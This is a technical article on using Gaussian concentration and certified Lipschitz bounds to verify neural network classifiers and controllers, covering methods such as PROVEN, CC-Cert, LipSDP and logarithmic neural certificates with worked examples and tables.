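Pr( f(x) ≥ E[f] + t ) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)).

Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov published a proof in the 1970s, and the inequality is often named after them. When L = 1, the probability that f exceeds its mean by 5 or more is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, whether x has one coordinate or a million.

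Tel Aviv University's lecture notes *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (2005) show that two random inputs are typically about √(2n) apart, which is 141 for n = 10,000. The Lipschitz condition alone would allow f to differ by 141 between them, but the difference is at most 6 for 98 percent of pairs. The notes also prove the stronger theorem that f has the same distribution as some function with the same Lipschitz constant applied to a single normally distributed number.

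### Why the dimension drops out

An elementary proof in the notes gives a slightly weaker bound. Let x and y be independent inputs, and let u = x cos α + y sin α, which moves along an arc from x to y as α goes from 0 to π/2. At every angle, the position u and the velocity v = y cos α − x sin α are independent standard Gaussian vectors.

Along the arc, f changes at the rate ∇f(u) · v, where the gradient ∇f(u) lists the slope of f in each coordinate and has length at most L. The velocity v has length about √n, but it is independent of u, so its component along the gradient is a standard normal variable whatever n is. Nearly all of the velocity is perpendicular to the gradient and does not contribute to the rate.

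The difference f(y) − f(x) is π/2 times the average of this rate over the arc. Since the exponential function is convex, for any λ > 0,

E[exp(λ(f(y) − E[f]))] ≤ E[exp(λ(f(y) − f(x)))] ≤ exp(π²λ²L²/8).

Then, by Markov's inequality, the probability that f exceeds its mean by at least t is no more than exp(π²λ²L²/8 − λt). Minimizing over λ gives the bound exp(−2t²/(π²L²)).

A straight line from x to y would not work, because its middle is much closer to the origin than typical inputs are. The arc avoids this but is π/2 times as long as its radius, which makes the constant worse. The standard proof gets the sharp constant from the *logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, which uses the size of a function's gradient to bound how unevenly its values can be spread. Let F(λ) = E[exp(λ(f − E[f]))]. The inequality implies that the derivative of ln F(λ)/λ is at most L²/2, so ln F(λ) ≤ λ²L²/2. Markov's inequality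 with λ = t/L² then gives the tail bound exp(−t²/(2L²)).

### A test based on the mean

The tester does not know E[f] but can estimate it. The average of f over N independent inputs is a function of nN independent normal numbers, and its Lipschitz constant is L/√N. The concentration inequality therefore applies to the average too. With confidence 1 − β, E[f] is above the sample mean by at most

s = L · √(2 ln(1/β)/N).

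Let a be the *mean margin*, the amount by which the sample mean is below zero. If a > s, then with confidence 1 − β the violation probability satisfies

V ≤ exp(−(a − s)²/(2L²)).

For L = 1, N = 100, a sample mean of −6 and β = 10⁻⁶, s is 0.53. The true mean is then at most −5.47, so the violation probability is at most 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Establishing the same bound with the one-variable scenario count would require about 44 million tests without a failure.

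The table shows how many tests are enough for β = 10⁻⁶ if the mean margin turns out to be 4, 6 or 7 times L.

| Limit on V | Scenario approach | a = 4L | a = 6L | a = 7L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 13,809 | 345 | 6 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | impossible | 50 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | impossible | impossible | 88 |

Some entries are impossible because more tests only reduce s. With a = 6L, the bound is still exp(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, even if the mean is known exactly. No proof could lower the bound much below 10⁻⁹, since the function f(x) = x₁ − 6 has L = 1 and mean −6, and is positive with probability 10⁻⁹.

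The result is very sensitive to L. If the true constant in the worked example were 2 instead of 1, the bound on the violation probability from the same 100 tests would rise to 4.7 percent. The Lipschitz bound must also hold everywhere the inputs can fall, which for Gaussian inputs is the whole space. A tester who has certified L only inside a large ball can extend f beyond the ball with the same L, apply the test to the extended function, and add the probability that an input falls outside the ball to the resulting bound.

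### Which distributions qualify

For Gaussian inputs with unequal or correlated coordinates, the tester replaces L with Lσ, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the input in any direction. If all n coordinates are copies of one standard normal number, σ is √n, so the bound depends on dimension again. Measuring the Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm avoids this dependence. The original bound then holds for any correlations, provided no coordinate has a variance above 1, as Tel Aviv University's notes show.

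The bound also applies to uniform inputs on the unit cube. A tester can generate each coordinate by applying the standard normal cumulative distribution function, whose slope is at most 1/√(2π), to a standard normal number. This makes f a function of Gaussian inputs with Lipschitz constant L/√(2π), and the bound becomes exp(−πt²/L²).

To guarantee a violation probability of at most 10⁻⁶, the concentration bound requires the mean of f on the cube to be at least 2.1L below zero. In nine dimensions, a single Lipschitz test at the center does better. Every point of the cube is within √9/2 = 1.5 of the center, so a margin of 1.5L there proves that every input is safe. The center test needs more margin than the concentration bound only in 18 or more dimensions.

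The textbook proof works for any distribution that satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, although the constant in the exponent can change. These include distributions with densities of the form exp(−U(x)), where U curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

If f is convex, the inputs can have any distributions, as long as they are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The upper-tail bound is again exp(−t²/(2L²)). *Notes on Talagrand's inequalities* (Cook, 2012) applies this result to the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix with bounded entries.

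Without convexity, the bound can fail. For example, suppose 10,000 fair coin tosses are each recorded as 0 or 1, and f is the Euclidean distance to the nearest outcome with at most 5,000 heads. Then f has L = 1 and a mean of about 3, but about 16 percent of the time there are at least 5,050 heads, which makes f at least √50, or about 7.1. For a convex function, the bound would limit the probability of exceeding the mean by that much to about 0.0002. A weaker inequality covers all Lipschitz functions of independent inputs between 0 and 1, but its bound is exp(−2t²/(nL²)), so the mean margin has to grow like √n.

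The Lipschitz bound does not apply to heavy-tailed inputs. The scenario approach still worked when Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested it on inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no mean.

The bound can also fail when inputs come from a mixture of distributions. Suppose a sensor is faulty for one input in 100,000, and the system fails on all of those inputs. A hundred tests will almost certainly include none of them, and the test in the worked example would give a limit about 30 times too low. To rule this out, the tester has to know the distribution's probabilities to within about the size of the limit. Checking them by sampling would take millions of draws, so this knowledge must come from another source, such as a simulator that generates the noise.

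### PROVEN and random noise on images

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, use concentration to bound the probability that random noise changes a classifier's prediction. They start from existing verifiers that enclose a network's output between two linear functions. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival. For noise of at most r per pixel, such a verifier finds a vector A and a number b for which

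g(x) ≥ A · x + b.

Let a now be the value of the right-hand side at the original image, which is also its mean under symmetric noise. The worst possible noise lowers it by r times the sum of the absolute entries of A. Independent noise mostly cancels. Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration bound for sums of independent bounded terms, limits the probability that the rival wins to

exp(−a²/(2r²‖A‖²)).

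Here r‖A‖ plays the role of L. The method needs no samples and no Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

For a failure probability of 0.0001, a must be at least 4.3r‖A‖. On a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the sum of the absolute entries of A can be as large as 28‖A‖, so the amount of noise certified could in theory increase more than sixfold. Weng and colleagues measured much smaller gains.

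| Network | Certified noise, worst case | Certified noise, 99.99% | Increase | Certified noise, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% | 0.05307 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% | 0.05818 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% | 0.01295 |
| Photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% | 0.00265 |
| Photographs, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% | 0.00210 |

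The reason is visible in the last column, where requiring a correct result only 5 percent of the time hardly raises the certified noise level. The rare tail therefore cannot be the main obstacle. The linear bounds must hold for all noise up to r, and they loosen as r grows until a reaches zero. In the photograph networks, a reaches zero soon after r passes the worst-case limit.

Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of at most r/3 per pixel. At r/3, each pixel stays within r of its original value 99.7 percent of the time, but if the noise is independent across 784 pixels, all of them do so in only about 12 percent of draws. The linear bounds may not hold outside that range, so this version is an approximation. A standard deviation of r/5.3 would keep all 784 pixels in range in 99.99 percent of draws.

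### CC-Cert and random transformations

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, certify classifiers against random rotations, shifts and changes in brightness. Let Z be the largest change that a transformation causes in any class probability, and let q be half the gap between the two highest probabilities. The prediction cannot change while Z < q. As in the Gaussian proof, Markov's inequality gives

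Pr(Z ≥ q) ≤ E[exp(λZ)] / exp(λq).

The Gaussian proof uses L to bound the average on the right. CC-Cert instead estimates that average from samples. For each image, it draws 200 transformations, tries 500 values of λ and keeps the lowest bound. It does this 30 times, takes the highest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9 for safety.

In one experiment, a standard network classified color photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees. It was correct at all 20 angles on a grid for 73.4 percent of 500 images. CC-Cert certified a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for 71.0 percent of the images and below 10⁻¹⁰ for 64.6 percent, using 6,000 transformed images per certificate. At the confidence Pautov and colleagues state, 1 − 2⁻³⁰, the one-number test would need about 200 billion images to certify the 10⁻¹⁰ limit.

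The saving depends on the assumption that the standard deviation of exp(λZ) is about as large as its mean. Suppose one transformation in 100,000 changes the prediction completely and the others change nothing. There is a 94 percent chance that all 6,000 samples miss it. If they do, every sampled Z is zero, and CC-Cert reports a failure probability of practically zero when the true one is 10⁻⁵. For large λ, the standard deviation of exp(λZ) is about 300 times its mean, but this can't be detected from samples that are all zero.

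The published results may contain such a case. For combined changes in scale and brightness, a standard network classified 10.2 percent of photographs correctly at every setting on the test grid, yet CC-Cert certified 10.4 percent at 10⁻¹⁰. If both figures come from the same 500 images, CC-Cert certified at least one image whose prediction changed at a tested setting.

Pautov and colleagues leave worst-case guarantees to future work. For rotations, a certified Lipschitz bound L, measured per unit of angle, could provide such a guarantee with only about L/m tests, because the grid covers a single angle.

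*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) applies CC-Cert to networks trained to be both small and robust. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) handles Gaussian inputs differently. It divides the input space, finds regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and calculates their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed range for the probability of safety. According to the paper, existing probabilistic verifiers suffer from the curse of dimensionality. The mean-based test avoids dividing the space, but it gives only an upper bound on the failure probability, and that bound can be far too high.

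### Rare failures close to ordinary inputs

A low failure probability offers little protection against someone who chooses the input. Suppose the total probability of unsafe inputs is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the chance that a standard normal number exceeds 5. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality (also covered in Tel Aviv University's notes), at least half of all inputs are within a distance of 5 of an unsafe one. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 100, and a change of length 5 spread evenly alters each coordinate by only 0.05. Random noise of this length would rarely lead to an unsafe input, but an attacker can search for a change that does.

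The same concentration that makes failures rare also makes random tests unlikely to find the worst case. Let n = 10,000 and f(x) = 50 − ‖x‖, with Gaussian inputs. Then L = 1 and the mean of f is about −50, so the failure probability is at most exp(−1,250), or about 10⁻⁵⁴³. Yet the system fails for every input shorter than 50, including x = 0. Among a million random inputs, the shortest typically has length about 96.6, so the highest sampled value of f is about −46.6, while the true maximum is 50.

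Assif and colleagues attribute the missed worst case in their twenty-dimensional example to this effect. One deliberate test at the origin would reveal the failure in the example with f(x) = 50 − ‖x‖. A tester who relies on concentration should therefore add tests at inputs that matter for other reasons, such as normal operating conditions.

### When L grows with the dimension

The concentration inequality contains no n, but L may depend on n. For f(x) = x₁ + … + xₙ − 6, the mean is −6 in every dimension and L = √n. Even with the mean known exactly, the bound on the failure probability is exp(−18/n), which is 14 percent for n = 9 and 84 percent for n = 100. The true failure probabilities are 2.3 and 27 percent, so the system also becomes less safe. In general, a bound of 10⁻⁶ requires a mean margin of at least 5.3L. If L grows like √n and the mean margin stays fixed, the test eventually gives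 no useful bound. For the average of the coordinates, L is 1/√n and the bound improves as n grows.

Scrivens's robot controllers show how much concentration can help. For the largest, with 17,408 parameters, the safe ball allowed random changes with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per parameter. Suppose the changes are Gaussian, the mean margin stays near the measured 0.203, and the proved L of 6,533 holds for nearly all changes. Concentration then permits a standard deviation of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. This is 25 times as large, because a factor of 5.3 replaces √n, which is 132. The guarantee applies only to random changes, and training updates are not random. With the estimated L of 8.50 instead of the proved one, the permitted deviation would be about 770 times larger again.

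## How a Lipschitz bound is certified and how its looseness changes the sample count

A tester can estimate L from sampled slopes, which tends to give too low a value, or prove a bound from the system's equations or a network's weights, which tends to give too high a value. For Scrivens's largest robot controller, the two values differed by a factor of about 770. An underestimate can make a guarantee false, while an overestimate only increases the number of samples needed, sometimes by many orders of magnitude.

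### Why sampled slopes give only a lower bound

The slope between two inputs x and y is |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖. No slope can exceed L, so the steepest slope in a sample is a lower bound on L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) concludes that a tester can derive a lower confidence bound on L from the data, but not an upper one unless they have sampled every possible input. According to *Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (2021), no test of L on a continuous domain can in general have a finite-sample guarantee, so an upper bound has to come from other knowledge of the function.

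Suppose f has slopes of at most 1 in the unit cube except in one of 10ⁿ small cells, where the slope reaches 100. A tester may have to sample every cell to find the steep one, just as verification may need many samples to find a hidden peak. The steep region could also be smaller than a cell, so no fixed number of samples is guaranteed to find it.

If the tester can measure gradients and knows that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, it can bound L from samples. A sample within η/M of the steepest point has a gradient of length at least L − η, so the longest sampled gradient plus η is a valid upper bound on L. To guarantee such a sample, the tester must cover the input set with balls of radius η/M. With distance measured in the largest-coordinate norm, M = 2 and η = 0.1, covering the unit cube takes 10ⁿ balls. The tester would also first have to prove the bound M, which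 is itself a Lipschitz constant for the gradient.

Without gradients, the task is harder still. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyzes the worst case, in which the steepest slope occurs at a single point. The tester then needs two samples near that point, on opposite sides of it and close to the line of steepest change.

### Extreme-value estimates and safety factors

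Many papers try to extrapolate from the sampled slopes to the largest possible one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Draw a batch of input pairs, calculate their slopes and record the steepest.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the recorded maxima.
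4. Use the fitted upper limit as the estimate of L.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a version for classifiers called CLEVER, which samples gradients near one input instead of slopes between pairs. The justification is a theorem about the maxima of large batches. If their distribution converges after rescaling, the limit must be one of three types, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. Bounded slopes do not guarantee this type, although *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) argues that they do. If the probability of a slope within s of L is exp(−1/s), the slopes are bounded but their maxima follow the Gumbel distribution, another of the three types. ReLU networks are also a poor fit for the theorem, because they are piecewise linear and their gradients take only finitely many values.

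*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) aims to overestimate L. It checks the fit with a statistical test at the 5 percent level and calculates a standard error for the upper limit. But if a steep region affects only one pair in a million, 50 batches of 1,000 pairs have a 95 percent chance of missing it, and the fit can then look excellent with a tiny standard error.

A safety factor has the same weakness. Scrivens used a factor of 2.5, but the example with the hidden cell would need a factor of 100. Sampled slopes are still useful alongside a certified bound, because the true L lies between the largest sampled slope and that bound.

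### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A tester who knows a neural network's weights can bound its Lipschitz constant L without running the network. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W stretches distances by at most a factor of the norm of W. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance. The product of the matrices' norms is therefore an upper bound on L.

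Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give a small example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the inputs of the two neurons by 4 and −1, a distance of 5. The second layer can at most double a change, so the product bound is 5 × 2 = 10.

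This is too high because the second layer doubles only the change in the second neuron, which is just 1. Tracking the neurons separately gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. Badings and colleagues do this with weighted norms, which they calculate from the last layer back to the first.

They then use the fact that ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|. If both neurons output z, the network would be the linear function 2x₁ + x₂, with a Lipschitz constant of 2. If both output |z|, the constant would be at most 6. The bound for ReLU is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4. This bound is exact because at x = (1, 0) only the first neuron is active and f rises by 4 per unit of x₁.

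### LipSDP

In the Euclidean norm, the two layers have norms of about 4.30 and 2.24, so the product bound is 9.62. The true constant is √17, or about 4.12. LipSDP, a method Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes this value exactly for this network.

Compare two inputs that differ by a vector v. Let pᵢ be the change in the input of neuron i, and qᵢ the change in its output. ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and the product qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for nonnegative weights on these products that prove the smallest possible bound. In the example, weights of 2 and 13.6 work:

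(q₁ + 2q₂)² + 2q₁(p₁ − q₁) + 13.6q₂(p₂ − q₂) ≤ 17‖v‖².

This inequality holds for all real values of v, q₁ and q₂, with p₁ = 4v₁ − v₂ and p₂ = v₂ − v₁. For an actual pair of inputs, the second and third terms are at least zero, so the squared change in output, (q₁ + 2q₂)², is at most 17‖v‖².

Finding the weights is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimization problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the product of layer norms corresponds to one permitted choice of weights, so the best choice never gives a looser bound than that product.

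LipSDP is slow for deep networks because its matrix grows with the number of neurons in the whole network. ECLipsE replaces the large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A faster version of ECLipsE uses formulas instead of a solver, and Syed and Hu derive a larger family of such formulas that improves on this version.

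Xu and Sivaranjani (2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*) calculate certified Lipschitz bounds for a small region of inputs instead of the whole space. Within a small region, many neurons are always on or always off, so the tester knows their slopes exactly. Near x = (0, 1) in the example, only the second neuron is active and L is about 2.83, so a tester could space tests there almost 1.5 times as far apart as with the global constant.

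### Accuracy and cost on image classifiers

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, compare methods that train a network while limiting its certified L. The table shows a method based on the layer-norm product and one based on a semidefinite program.

| Images | Bound used in training | Accuracy | Certified L | Time | Memory |
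|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Norm product | 99% | 26.0 | 450 s | 0.2 GB |
| Handwritten digits | Semidefinite | 98% | 14.8 | 179 s | 2.6 GB |
| Small photographs | Norm product | 77% | 35.5 | 5,520 s | 0.5 GB |
| Small photographs | Semidefinite | 80% | 14.8 | 2,777 s | 60 GB |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Norm product | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 s | 5.3 GB |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Semidefinite | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 s | 117 GB |

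Each row is for a separately trained network, so the differences in L come from both the training and the bound. For the ImageNet network, even the lower L is too large to be of much use, because a margin of 10 between the top two class scores would certify a radius of only about 0.00013.

ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a cheaper method that checks each layer only on a random low-dimensional subspace. It reached L = 65,464 on ImageNet with 5.4 GB of memory, and they state that the bound holds with high probability. A random subspace contains only a small part of any particular direction, however, so the check could miss a layer's steepest one. They also present a theorem that equates LipSDP with the product of layer norms, which the two-neuron example contradicts.

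### Networks built to have L at most 1

Designers can avoid a loose bound by giving every layer a norm of at most 1. The product is then at most 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Add a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix toward an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. This gets close to a norm of 1 but does not guarantee it.
- Train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into a suitable weight matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every θ.
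- Start from orthogonal matrices and use an optimizer whose steps keep them orthogonal.

LipNeXt (2026), the largest network cited, uses the third approach and scales to a billion parameters. It uses low-precision arithmetic to save compute, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the calculation.

Small errors in the norm estimates multiply across layers. A common way to normalize a layer is to divide by an estimate of its norm from the power method, which approaches the true norm from below. If every estimate is 1 percent too low, a network with 100 layers could have an L of about 2.7 instead of 1. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above.

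The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because they multiply inputs by one another. Designers have replaced them with variants that do have one, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier, even a black box, into a smoothed classifier with a known bound on L. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and averages the classifier's outputs. After a fixed rescaling, the averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and it is probabilistic because the user has to estimate the average by sampling at every input.

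### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study one of the simplest kinds of network, a sum of ReLU neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ · x) + … + ReLU(a_H · x).

This function is convex, so its minimum is easy to find. Its gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors aᵢ of the active neurons, and L is the length of the longest sum over all subsets of these vectors. With H = 128 neurons, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ subsets. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether L reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in the size of the network.

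As x varies, only some subsets of neurons can be active together, and an exact method can list them. For H = 128, the upper bound on the number of these subsets rises from 256 when the input dimension n is 2 to about 2.9 trillion when n is 9.

A safety certificate needs a proved upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, not its exact value. The norm product and LipSDP both provide one in polynomial time. The hardness result implies that no polynomial-time method can be exact on every network unless P = NP, but the error might be small. In nine dimensions, an L that is 10 percent too high means a grid needs only about 2.4 times as many samples. For a fixed accuracy, the computation also grows more slowly with network size for approximation than for exact calculation. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, under a standard assumption, the computation needed for higher accuracy must still grow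 faster in higher dimensions.

### From the controller to the closed loop

A certificate for a controlled system depends on three functions: the certificate B, the dynamics and the controller. Badings and colleagues combine their constants L_B, L_f and L_π as follows. If two states are a distance s apart, the controller's actions differ by at most L_π · s. The state and action together differ by at most (1 + L_π) · s in the norm that adds up coordinate changes. The next states therefore differ by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · s, and B at the next state changes by at most

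K = L_B · L_f · (1 + L_π)

per unit of distance. The errors in the factors multiply. If each is twice too large, K is eight times too large, and a grid in four dimensions needs 4,096 times as many points.

The formula can be loose even when every constant is exact. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + u and the controller sets u = −0.7x. The closed loop is 0.5x, so nearby states get closer together. But L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, and the formula gives 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04 because it drops the minus sign. A tester who knows both functions can analyze the closed loop directly and get 0.5.

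The Lipschitz bound over T steps is the one-step bound raised to the power T, so reachable sets can also grow exponentially with the horizon. In this example, the true constant after ten steps is about 0.001, while the bound is 1,248. A barrier certificate avoids this growth because each of its conditions involves only one step.

### What a loose bound costs

In a covering argument in n dimensions, an L that is ten times too large makes the spacing between tests ten times smaller and multiplies the number of tests by 10ⁿ. In the Gaussian concentration bound, exp(−a²/(2L²)), where a is the mean margin, the same error divides the exponent by 100. The table assumes that a is six times the true L and that the tester knows a exactly.

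| Bound used for L | Grid tests, n = 2 | Grid tests, n = 3 | Grid tests, n = 9 | Bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.5 times too large | 2.3× | 3.4× | 38× | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 times too large | 4× | 8× | 512× | 0.011 |
| 10 times too large | 100× | 1,000× | 10⁹× | 0.84 |

More tests can compensate for a loose Lipschitz bound when the tester uses a grid, at least in low dimensions. A tester who relies on concentration needs a tighter L or a larger mean margin instead, because more tests cannot compensate for the loose bound.

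### Logarithmic neural certificates

Badings and colleagues showed in 2024 how much difference a smaller L can make in practice when verifying neural network controllers that must bring a noisy system to a target without entering an unsafe set. The standard certificate is at most 1 in every initial state and at least 1/u in every unsafe state, where u is the permitted failure probability. Its expected value must fall at every step outside the target. If the initial and unsafe sets are a distance D apart, the certificate must rise by at least 1/u − 1 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least (1/u − 1)/D. For u = 10⁻⁶, this is 999,999/D.

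They trained a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate rather than the certificate itself. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/u), which is 13.8 for u = 10⁻⁶. The step condition is also easier to check, because a grid error of δ in the logarithm multiplies the original certificate by at most exp(δ), whether the certificate is large or small there. The older method used the steepest slope of the original certificate everywhere, including where it was nearly flat. In one worked example with u = 10⁻⁴, the new condition allowed a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so a two-dimensional grid needed at least 3,600 times fewer points.

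They combined this with the tighter network bounds from the two-neuron example. The table shows the highest probability of success that each version verified for at least eight of ten random seeds, with a 30-minute limit per run.

| System | Both changes | Logarithm only | Tighter L only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n = 2 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Linear with harder layout, n = 2 | 99.9999% | 99% | none | none |
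| Pendulum, n = 2 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 90% | 80% |
| Collision avoidance, n = 2 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99% | 80% |
| Planar robot, n = 3 | 99.99% | none | none | none |

The logarithm accounts for most of the improvement on the pendulum and collision problems, but the harder layout and the robot needed both changes. Dimension still limited the method. In a preliminary test with four state coordinates, it verified 99.99 percent within 90 minutes for only five of ten random seeds.

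Computing a tighter L can also take too long to be worthwhile. Badings and colleagues computed each constant in 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, an exact solver, returned a first value about 40 percent larger after 0.5 seconds and usually took more than 100 seconds to find a tighter value than theirs. Their method recalculates L in every round of verification, and a full round took only about 20 seconds.

Later methods such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local have reduced the computation needed to get tight bounds for deep networks. Later work on this type of certificate includes *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which cites the logarithmic version.

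### Training for a small L

A designer can also train the network to have a smaller L, but the certified radius depends only on the ratio m/L. For example, dividing a classifier's final scores by ten divides both L and the margin m by ten, which leaves every certified radius unchanged.

ul Abdeen and colleagues report how accuracy changed in two of their tests. On a two-dimensional classification task, their training method reduced the certified L from 339.1 to 35.2, while accuracy fell from 96.0 to 91.2 percent. On handwritten digits, L fell from 140.6 to 9.8 and accuracy rose slightly, from 96.5 to 97.1 percent. In both cases the training loss, which is lower when the network favors the correct class more strongly, about doubled. This suggests that margins shrank too. Without the margins, the reduction in L does not show how much the certified radii improved.

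Designers keep the ratio high by training for the margin directly. For a network with a known L, the loss can penalize every image whose margin is below √2 · L · r, where r is the desired radius. Brau and colleagues describe a *temperature* setting, higher values of which increase the share of images certified at large radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Adding computer-generated training images has raised the certified share by up to 8 percentage points.

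Limiting L does not by itself prevent a network from representing a good classifier. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with L = 1 on a bounded set, at least when there is a single output. Such networks can therefore in principle separate two classes whose examples are far enough apart, but training may not find the right weights.

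Lowering a controller's Lipschitz constant L_π can reduce the margin faster than it reduces the Lipschitz bound on the certificate's change per step. In the earlier system 1.2x + u, setting u = −gx gives L_π = g. If g is below 0.2, the state grows at every step, so there is no decrease to certify. With B(x) = |x|, the certificate falls by g − 0.2 per step at x = 1, for g up to 1.2. The composed Lipschitz bound for this change is 1.2(1 + g) + 1. Lowering g from 1.2 to 0.3 reduces the bound from 3.64 to 2.56 but reduces the margin from 1 to 0.1, so the tests near x = 1 must be seven times as close together.

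Badings and colleagues penalized large Lipschitz constants when they trained the controllers in their main comparison. They also tried controllers trained without the penalty, using four standard algorithms. For the two-dimensional systems, most of these still passed verification at 99.9999 percent, although some combinations of algorithm and settings repeatedly ran out of time. Longer training tended to make verification slightly slower.
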